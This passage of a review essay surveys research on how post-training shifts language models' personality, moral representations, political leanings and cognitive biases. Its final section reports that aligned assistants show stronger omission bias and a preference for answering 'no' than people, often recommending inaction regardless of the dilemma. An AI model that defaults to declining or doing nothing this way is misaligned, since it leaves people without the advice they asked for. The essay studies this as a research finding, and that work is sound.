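Training can change a model's decisions along with its self-description. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to make two versions of each of four small aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families. (They call the starting models "base", but these had already been through post-training.) The training data were 12,159 pairs of answers. One version learned to prefer "thinking" answers, which emphasize logic and consistency, and the other "feeling" answers, which emphasize personal values and other people. The distinction comes from the Myers-Briggs test, which psychologists generally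 trust less than the Big Five.

The training changed answers to the questionnaire as intended. Llama 3.2 3B chose the feeling option on 63% of the items before training, compared with 83% for the feeling version and 39% for the thinking version. Accuracy on maths, science and reading questions mostly changed by about a percentage point or less, so the training had not simply damaged the models.

Liu and colleagues then tested the models on decisions that have no obvious connection to the questionnaire. In one task, the model interprets an indirect reply, such as "I have an early start tomorrow" in answer to an invitation. In another, it chooses between a gambling machine it has seen played once and one it has seen played three times. The table shows how often two of the models made each choice.

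| Choice | Llama 3.2 3B: original / thinking / feeling | Qwen2.5 7B: original / thinking / feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an indirect reply unclear | 24 / 3 / 72 | 64 / 64 / 67 |
| Picks the machine it has seen less of | 74 / 84 / 31 | 34 / 37 / 31 |
| Asks for more information about a recommended film | 21 / 6 / 75 | 65 / 65 / 68 |
| Accepts a travel proposal | 29 / 39 / 19 | 27 / 28 / 26 |

The effects are very large in the small Llama model and slight in the Qwen model, but wherever there is a difference, it is in the same direction in both. How much a trained personality affects decisions seems to depend heavily on the model.

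The researchers also tested whether an instruction could undo the training. They told the feeling version to use a thinking preference, and the thinking version to use a feeling preference. With the thinking prompt, the feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B picked the less familiar machine 66% of the time, up from 31%. The original model picked it 79% of the time with the same prompt. The instruction removed most of the difference between the two models, but not all of it.

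Liu and colleagues report that 73.9% of 138 such comparisons kept the direction of the trained shift. This is a generous count because it includes cases where nothing shifted. For example, both Llama models always took the earlier of two payments, whatever their training or prompt, and all four of those comparisons count as kept. Without the comparisons that contain a zero shift, the share is just under 70%.

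It is also doubtful that the models learned a personality. Liu and colleagues also trained three of the models on the other Myers-Briggs scales. Introversion, intuition and perceiving (a preference for keeping options open) all led to more "unclear" judgements and more requests for information than their opposites, as feeling had. It would be odd for four separate traits to have the same effect. Perhaps the example answers for these four were more tentative, and the models learned to answer the same way. In that case, the training would still have changed their decisions, but the names of the traits would be misleading.

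The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues tested whether a self-description predicts behaviour, and whether a prompt can change both. Liu and colleagues changed the model itself and compared versions that differed only in their last round of training. They also tested prompts, with results much like those of Han and colleagues. Given a choice of lotteries, the original Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier one 54% of the time, and this fell to about 23% with either the thinking prompt or the feeling prompt. Prompting therefore changed the model's behaviour, but the difference between the two traits had no visible effect.

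The DPO result is more relevant to what preference fine-tuning does. It shows that a modest number of preference pairs can alter choices that the pairs never mention, which is hard to explain on a strict version of the surface account. Ordinary post-training may not have such effects, because Liu and colleagues chose their pairs to differ in exactly this way.

### Moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of base and aligned models on moral foundations. It examines whether models distinguish the five foundations internally and whether post-training changes this. The study covers seven pairs of models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, one Qwen3 model and Mistral 7B.

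Yu and colleagues began with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation, plus a comparison set about social conventions, such as someone wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the convention scenarios. This gives a direction in activation space that should point towards care. They did the same for the other foundations.

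To check the directions, they used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far each post lay along the relevant direction, and then how well this separated the moral posts from the comparison posts:

separation = (distance between the two sets of scores) / (typical spread within a set)

The distance is how far, on average, the scores in one set would have to move to match those in the other. A separation of 1 means an average move of one standard deviation.

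All seven base models separated all five foundations, with values between 0.16 and 0.71. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral distinctions come from pretraining. That seems right, but the separation is weak. The models did worst on loyalty, where a typical base model scored a loyalty post above a comparison post only about 56% of the time (chance is 50%). Even Qwen2.5 7B, the best base model, averaged only about 66% across the foundations.

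The effect of post-training differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B the separation for care rose by 0.35, and in Mistral 7B the separation for sanctity (also called purity) rose by 0.25. In Qwen2.5 7B it fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The larger Qwen models mostly showed smaller falls, and Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed. The method is somewhat biased towards finding falls, because it compares each base model with its post-trained version at the layer where the base model does best. This bias may partly explain the falls in the Qwen models, but it can't explain the rises in Llama and Mistral.

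The Llama models also became more consistent from layer to layer, improving much more than any other family. In the base 8B model, the direction pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers, meaning that moral posts scored lower than comparison posts. After post-training, this fell to 4%. For the 70B model, it fell from 25% to 3%.

The internal structure doesn't match moral foundations theory very well. The theory groups care with fairness, as concerns about individuals, and loyalty with authority and purity, as concerns about the group. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable in all 14, so a model's separate scores for them may measure nearly the same thing. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and alignment both reward compliance, which would bring fairness, loyalty and authority closer together. Post-training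 can't be the main reason, though, because fairness was already closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models.

### From representation to answers

A model can represent a moral distinction without using it when it answers. Yu and colleagues tested whether models use these distinctions by steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs. If adding the care direction makes the model agree more with the care items, the direction has some influence on its answers. Steering had the intended effect in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The scores rose or fell roughly in proportion to how much of the direction the researchers added.

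Here too, the effect of post-training depended on the model family. The average response to steering rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. It fell in all four Qwen pairs, where the base models responded about two to four times as strongly as the aligned ones. So alignment does not consistently strengthen or flatten a model's moral concerns. These figures also measure how easily steering changes a model's answers, not which foundations the model endorses without steering.

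Steering a model along the care direction raises its care score, but so would a direction that made the model agree with everything. To test for wider effects, Yu and colleagues used a second questionnaire, on general values, and corrected the scores for any general tendency to answer high or low. They steered the models away from authority and towards care. This should raise the scores for universalism and benevolence, lower those for tradition and conformity, and make the models describe themselves as more liberal.

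Leaving out the political item, 76% of the results went in the predicted direction. Counting it, each model had seven predictions to meet:

| Model | Base: predictions met | Aligned: predictions met |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1 | 2 |

In Mistral, the connection between moral concerns and wider values appeared only after post-training, while in Qwen2.5 post-training weakened a connection already present in the base models. In Qwen3, the predictions mostly failed both before and after post-training. The developers used different data and methods, and one to three model pairs per family are too few to show which of those differences was responsible.

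Yu and colleagues also broke the directions down into narrower features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few simpler patterns. In the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, one care feature responded to physical suffering and another to emotional distress. The features matched fairness and loyalty best in the base version of that model, and care and sanctity best in the aligned version. Some or all of this difference could come from the autoencoders rather than from a change in moral priorities, because the two versions' autoencoders were trained on different data and had different rules for which features become active.

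The political item gave the clearest sign that post-training had made an answer resistant to steering. On this item, the model places itself on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Steering towards care made all three Qwen2.5 base models rate themselves as more liberal, with slopes between −0.59 and −0.68. In the aligned versions, all three slopes were zero to three decimal places. Yu and colleagues attribute the weak results on this item partly to RLHF, which they think discourages models from stating a political position. The aligned Qwen2.5 models still shifted slightly on several of the values, so steering still had some effect on them.

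## Political opinion surveys

Opinion polls record how each social group answered, so researchers can use them to find out which groups a model most resembles and whether post-training changes that.

### Early findings

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked the American public, on topics from abortion to automation. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of which they classed as base models, and compared each model's option probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they worked out how many places along the answer scale the model's answers would have to move, on average, to match the group's:

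score = 1 − (average places moved) / (number of options − 1)

A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the averages for OpenAI's base model davinci and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. (The two may differ in more than their post-training.)

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
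| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates, while the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals. Davinci was also closer to people earning under $30,000 than to those earning over $100,000, whereas text-davinci-003 was closer to the higher earners. However, text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group, including liberals, though the distance grew least for liberals.

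This score, too, is higher for a model that spreads its answers. If a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83, while one that always gives the group's most common answer scores only 0.67. The RLHF model was closer to the second case, putting more than 99% of its probability on one option for most questions. It chose approval of Joe Biden over 99% of the time, a higher rate than among real Democrats. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers instead, it matched liberals and moderates well. The model's political lean was therefore real, but much of the drop in its scores came from concentrating its answers on a single option.

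The effect of human feedback seems to vary by model and topic. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed closest to moderates, like the base models, and text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used contentious questions written by language models. Santurkar and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence that feedback-trained models express left-leaning views, for instance on gun rights. Such questions show which side a model takes, but comparing its spread of answers with a real group's requires poll data.

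Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 aligned models, ten times each. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale, where −10 is far left, and −4.19 on the social scale, where −10 is the libertarian end. Most of the other tests gave similar results, but the Nolan Test put most of the models in the centre, and Rozado could not explain why.

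Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored near the political centre, as did randomly chosen answers. About 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for the aligned models. Even the usable answers were doubtful, because Rozado's automatic classifier agreed with a human reading of the base models' replies only 56% of the time. Rozado called the base results inconclusive and suggested that pretraining might create a political lean that shows only once fine-tuning enables a model to answer questions properly, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral.

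### Three models before and after post-training

Aldahoul and colleagues made the same comparison with newer models and a better measure. They took policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, and used the single dimension along which voters' answers differed most as a scale. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

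They then tested the base and aligned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 2022 and 2024 questions. They asked each version every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and kept its most common answer.

The base models scored within about a point of voters who lean to neither party, except for Llama 3.1 70B on the 2022 questions, which scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats. The aligned versions all scored near the strong Democrats, at around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 questions, where strong Democrats averaged −2.53.

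| Model | Shift to the left, 2022 | Shift to the left, 2024 | Conservative answers in 2022, base | Conservative answers in 2022, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 17 of 41 | 9 of 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 12 of 46 | 8 of 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 21 of 45 | 9 of 46 |

(The counts are the ones that fit the percentages and variances in the paper. Its percentages seem to include unanswered questions in the total, which makes Falcon's base version look more liberal than it was.)

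Differences between the models also shrank, at least on the 2022 questions, where the three base models were more than two points apart and their aligned versions nearly coincided. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that alignment introduces the partisan lean or greatly amplifies it. They can't tell which part of post-training is responsible, though the checkpoint study by Bhatia and colleagues suggests it is supervised fine-tuning.

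They also report that post-training makes a model's politics more coherent, because the variance of its answers falls. That fall is a result of the shift toward liberal answers, not a separate finding. If every answer is scored +1 for conservative or −1 for liberal, and p is the share of conservative answers, the variance is 4p(1 − p). A model whose conservative answers drop from 47% to 20% must therefore have a lower variance, whether or not its opinions are more coherent.

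The lean also depends on the kind of question. All 41 aligned models in the main 2022 comparison leaned Democratic. When Aldahoul and colleagues had aligned models vote on bills from Congress or decide Supreme Court cases, the models' choices split much more evenly between the parties. The researchers note that the text of a bill or a case rarely makes clear which side is liberal.

### Whether base models are really centrist

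Since guessing also produces a central score, the meaning of the shift depends on what the base models were doing.

Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version chose the first option on every question. The other three gave the same most common answer under both option orders more than 85% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random choice, so they were not simply choosing by position.

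But a model that answered "Support" to every question would pass this check, and it would look moderate if that was the conservative answer about half the time. Keeping only the most common answer also hides how consistent the model was, because a model that answers "Support" six times out of ten gets the same score as one that does so every time.

In the table, Qwen's base model gave 21 conservative answers out of 45 and Falcon's gave 17 out of 41, both well within what coin flips would produce. Llama's gave 12 out of 46, and coin flips would give 12 or fewer only about one time in a thousand. So Llama's base model, which already leaned left, showed the clearest sign of a political position, and it moved least with fine-tuning. With three models this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if base models look centrist partly because their answers don't reflect the content of the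 questions.

Open-ended writing gives a base model more of a chance, because it doesn't have to follow the format of a test. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, again found base models near the centre on three orientation tests, but three other measures put them slightly to the left:

- Their text used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "affordable care", somewhat more than phrases typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget".
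- Their policy recommendations were more often left-leaning, according to GPT-4o mini.
- They wrote more positively about left-wing public figures than about right-wing ones, according to the same model.

Aligned models leaned the same way on all three measures, generally more strongly. The phrase count is the weakest measure because, as Rozado notes, the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. Base models also write a lot of incoherent text, which would make any lean they have look smaller than it is.

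These base models most likely have a mild left-wing lean that multiple-choice tests largely miss. Post-training strengthens it, but some of the measured shift comes from models learning to answer the questions at all.

### The dispute over forced choices

The Political Compass test has no neutral option, so the test-taker has to agree or disagree, strongly or not, with each statement, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models had used prompts meant to force the models to choose. They argue that if a model wouldn't pick a side by default, the side it picks when forced to is poor evidence of its values.

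The researchers tested ten aligned models with the usual four options but didn't instruct them to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one 76% of the time. Of 100 invalid replies the researchers read, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% refused outright.

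Later prompts applied more pressure, and the last one said that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model chose an option. GPT-3.5 usually complied, GPT-4 rarely did, and the Llama 2 models became less cooperative when prompts included threats.

Small changes in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" the statements, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. Its most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Across ten wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

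Rozado accepts the objection to forced choices but rejects the comparison to a spinning arrow, because the results consistently leaned left across models, tests and repeated runs. Röttger and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since both models in their wording test stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. An average over 62 statements can lean the same way even when a third of the individual answers flip. The direction of the lean is therefore much better established than its size or a model's view on any one issue.

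The format remains in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for comparing many models, but warns that the results describe positions on the test, not unconstrained political reasoning. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) let eight aligned models answer only by agreeing or disagreeing, and all eight scored as left-wing and libertarian. Three of them scored −0.917 on economic questions, where −1 means agreeing with every left-wing statement and rejecting every right-wing one. Because a two-option format records slight and strong preferences identically, scores this close to −1 do not necessarily indicate extreme views.

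Pollsters also press undecided voters to say which way they lean, and the answers are informative. What matters for a chatbot is whether the lean appears when nobody presses. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. They put the questions to five newer models and had three other models judge the new replies alongside ChatGPT's originals, as liberal, conservative or neutral. For 883 questions with complete judgments, the majority verdicts included these:

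| Source of the replies | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (originals) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Most replies were neutral, so a forced-choice test greatly exaggerates how often these models take sides. When the models did take a side, they more often took the liberal one, as the tests would predict. But the tests predicted the models' ranking poorly. GPT models were among the most liberal on the survey questions, yet they gave neutral replies most often here. The judging was also rough, since the three judges agreed with one another only moderately and all came from companies whose models they were judging.

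### A test with role-play

Another reason to avoid forced choices, given by Khetan and Khetan (2026) in *PoliticsBench*, is that developers may tell an assistant not to comply with them. They quote xAI's instructions to Grok, which allow it to ignore the required format when a subjective political question forces a partisan response. A test that discards such replies as invalid excludes behaviour that the developer wanted.

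Their alternative is a set of 20 role-play scenarios, each in four stages. In one, about gender and sport, the model plays a parent whose daughter captains a team and thinks the situation is unfair but is afraid to speak. By the third stage, the model must say whether her athletic opportunity or her social and moral standing is non-negotiable. At every stage, it writes the character's private thoughts and a reply.

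Three judge models rate each response from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five traits, such as egalitarianism, count as left-wing, and five, such as respect for tradition, count as right-wing. The weighted total runs from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, which is not reliably different from zero, but the paper elsewhere gives its score as −17.8 and −22.7.

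These scores overstate the lean, because the scale counts balance as left-wing. Its left-wing traits include "nuanced pragmatism", the tendency to weigh competing values, and its right-wing traits include moral certainty. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5, so an assistant that had learned to see both sides would look moderately left-wing on this test. Nuanced pragmatism accounts for 6.8 of Claude's 27.6 points, and moral certainty accounts for 7.9 of Grok's 17.8 points to the right.

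The objection to forced choices also partly applies to the role-play. The models committed to positions more strongly than when asked for their views directly (4.5 against 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 5), but the later stages require them to commit. Khetan and Khetan also acknowledge that they can't distinguish the model's own tendencies from those of the character it is playing. On the persona account, that distinction is blurry anyway because the assistant is itself a character.

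The paper also compares a "base" Qwen model with a tuned one and finds almost the same score, 25.7 and 26.1. This comparison probably doesn't measure the effect of post-training, because the supposed base model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, appears to be an earlier assistant release.

### Political content in the training data

If pretraining creates a political lean and post-training strengthens it, the training data for both stages may contain that lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for it in OLMo 3 7B's training data. They sampled English documents from each stage, excluding the code and mathematics collections, and used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

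| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main part | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Pretraining, final part | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contains less political content than the pretraining data, and that content is much more one-sided. The left-leaning shares may be underestimated, since the classifier was more likely to miss left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The main pretraining set is also far larger, at about 4 terabytes compared with about 3 gigabytes for the SFT set.

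The DPO figures are the hardest to interpret because DPO depends on the difference between the two answers in a pair. If both lean left, the pair adds to the left-leaning share but does little to move the model left. If only the rejected answer leans left, training pushes the model away from the left. A single share for the whole set doesn't show how many pairs fall into each case.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration and the environment. They used 239 statements from European voting guides, and each model answered each statement 2,160 times, in 72 combinations of wording and instructions. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later checkpoints, but more weakly. This is better evidence of a lean in a base model than one run of a multiple-choice test, because averaging over many wordings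 would remove much of the effect of any one phrasing.

The positions in the data and in the answers matched closely. The correlation was 0.92 between the base model and the main pretraining set, 0.96 between the SFT checkpoint and the SFT data, and 0.93 between the DPO checkpoint and the DPO data. The researchers say plainly that this does not establish a cause, and there are several reasons to take that seriously:

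- Each correlation rests on eight issues. The 95% interval for the first runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the differences between stages mean very little.
- The datasets resemble one another. The four pretraining sets in the study (two of them behind other models) had an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore probably match a dataset it had never seen.
- Correlation ignores size. If post-training doubled the strength of every opinion, the correlation would stay exactly the same.

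The third point matters because Ceron and colleagues take the small rise in correlation after the base stage as a sign that pretraining had already established the match between data and answers. Pretraining may have determined which side the model takes on each issue, but the correlation doesn't show how strongly the model takes that side, which is what changed most in the comparison of Falcon, Llama and Qwen.

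The model did not favour policies that its training documents mostly opposed, which would have been evidence against the data as the source of its political answers. But data without political content could also shape those answers. Rozado suggests that a model might generalize from cultural norms in its fine-tuning examples to political questions, and a count of political documents would miss this.

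A second audit also linked models' opinions to their pretraining data but, unlike the first, found no significant correlation with post-training data. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) tested eight aligned models on 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects like abortion and voting rights. The models' answers followed the opinions in pretraining text more closely than those of surveyed Americans. Individual court cases are much narrower subjects than welfare or migration, and a few gigabytes of example conversations may contain hardly any documents about a particular case. For most of the models, the researchers also had to use a public dataset that only approximated the real pretraining data. Testing whether the one-sided SFT examples caused the shift would require training the same base model with and without them.

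## Cognitive biases and the prediction of human decisions

Decision tasks record what a model chooses, whereas questionnaires record how it describes itself and its opinions. Psychologists have used such tasks for decades to study cognitive biases, and researchers can use the records of people's choices to test how well a model predicts them. Post-training seems to give models some well-known human biases, but it also makes them worse at predicting what humans do.

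### Two versions of one choice

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two phones. Brand 1 costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and Brand 2 costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. Then the store adds a third phone that costs $440 and has a rating of 50. It is worse than Brand 2 on both price and quality, so nobody should buy it, and it shouldn't affect the choice between the other two. But it makes Brand 2 look good by comparison, and people become more likely to choose Brand 2. Psychologists call this the decoy effect.

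Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, gave language models many choices like this one, with and without the decoy, and counted how often each model picked the target (here Brand 2):

bias score = (share choosing the target with the decoy) − (share choosing it without)

A model that picks the target 90% of the time with the decoy and 70% without it scores 0.20. A score of 0 means the decoy made no difference overall, and a negative score means the decoy made the model pick the target less often.

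They tested two other biases in the same way. One is the certainty effect. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but they also tend to prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice only multiplies both chances of winning by four, so someone who dislikes risk may prefer the $3,000, but should then prefer it both times.

The other is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, but many people accept the argument because they know the conclusion is true. The comparison version replaces the real words with invented ones, such as "zint" and "thade", that nobody has beliefs about. The score is the extra accuracy a model gains when its beliefs point to the right answer, and valid and invalid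 arguments are scored separately.

### Biases after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions. In the table, text-davinci-002 had instruction tuning, and text-davinci-003 had both instruction tuning and RLHF.

| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty effect | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
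|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

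The tuned models nearly always score higher. Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct had only instruction tuning, so preference optimization isn't needed to raise the scores. The change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 suggests that RLHF can raise them further, at least for the certainty effect, but OpenAI never published exactly how the two models differ.

The target's share of choices clearly fell in only one case, when Flan-T5 was given a more expensive target. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so the target's share had little room to rise. Adding an even more expensive decoy drew choices away from the target, although the decoy was the worse product.

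The low scores of the base models are harder to interpret. Davinci almost always chose the last product listed. On the belief items, a model would score 0 if it either reasoned perfectly or guessed. Among the three GPT-3 models, accuracy on the logic problems and belief bias rose together, which suggests that davinci's low score came from guessing. A model can show belief bias only if the content of a question affects its answer. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the model was free of bias before tuning, and the same caution applies to the base models that scored near the political centre.

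The bias may already exist in base Mistral, before fine-tuning. When Itzhak and colleagues added a few unrelated choices to the prompt to show the format, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral Instruct scored without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, though.

These models are old, but newer ones still show the biases. GPT-4, tested with one example in the prompt, scored lower than text-davinci-003 on the certainty effect (0.20 against 0.43) and much higher on the decoy effect with a more expensive target (0.38 against 0.00). *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found answers consistent with a cognitive bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models and more specific prompts reduced the biases but did not remove them.

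### Swapping the instruction data

Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct differ in both base model and instruction data, so comparing them can't show where their biases came from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated the effects of the base model and the instruction data by swapping instruction data between models, which the paper calls cross-tuning.

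The experiment used T5 11B and OLMo 7B, whose training data is public. T5's usual instruction data is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with short questions and answers. OLMo's is Tulu 2, which consists of conversations with an assistant. Tuning raised T5's belief score on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 but lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

Before swapping anything, the researchers measured how much the scores change by chance. Fine-tuning depends on a random seed, a number that determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. They tuned each model three times on its own data, changing only the seed, and measured 32 biases each time. Thirty of the tests came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 30,000 items. For example, one anchoring item is a question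 about what share of a budget to allocate, and its biased version begins with a question about whether the share should be more than 74%.

Some biases were stable across seeds, but others were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. The average over three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' own tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). A score from one training run is therefore not very reliable, and every score in the 2023 table comes from a single run.

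They then swapped the datasets, tuning T5 on Tulu 2 and OLMo on Flan, again with three seeds each, and described every resulting model by its 32 bias scores. The scores should be similar among all the models tuned on Flan if the data determines the biases, or among all the T5 models if the base model does.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
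| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models that shared a base model were about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, compared with about 4% for models that shared data and about 1% for random groups. The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups by their scores on individual scenarios, without labels. The groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

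So the base model matters more than the instruction data, but 11% is not a large difference, and much of the variation follows neither. The method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence, since the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. They partly addressed this by testing versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fully fine-tuned on Tulu 2 or on shared ChatGPT conversations, and those models also grouped by base model. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture too, so "pretraining" here includes every difference between the models before tuning. The controlled runs used only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what preference optimization would do.

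Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates latent biases that fine-tuning then reveals. This conclusion resembles the surface account, and it would reconcile their result with the 2023 finding that tuned models looked more biased than base models. But their experiment can't distinguish a bias hidden in the base model from a tendency to acquire it during tuning, because either would make the final pattern of biases follow the base model. The Mistral result, which used example choices in the prompt, is better evidence for a hidden bias because it involved no training, but it concerns only one bias in one model.

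### Doing nothing and saying no

Some biases are stronger in assistants than in people, and at least one seems to be absent in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with the assistants GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

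Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. People have an omission bias in such cases, meaning they judge harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow by doing nothing. The assistants' omission bias was stronger, and they usually recommended doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a household decides whether to save water in a drought. The assistants were more altruistic than people in these cases, but omission bias may explain much of the difference. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it did not.

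The second bias is a preference for the word "no". For example, you might be on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether you leave the call to help, and another asks whether you stay on it. A consistent person would say no to one and yes to the other. Models often said no to both, so their advice changed with the wording.

Asking the question both ways separates a preference for answering "no" from a preference for doing nothing. Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether to leave and 50% of the time when asked whether to stay. It then recommends leaving 20% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second. The gap of 30 percentage points comes from its preference for "no". Averaged over both wordings, it recommends leaving 35% of the time, and the 15-point shortfall from an even split reflects its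 preference for doing nothing.

A third study tested 491 people and several models on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The wording gap averaged 4.6 points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. This is consistent with Braun's finding that models lean towards "no" on yes-or-no questions.

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that Cheung and colleagues then looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases.

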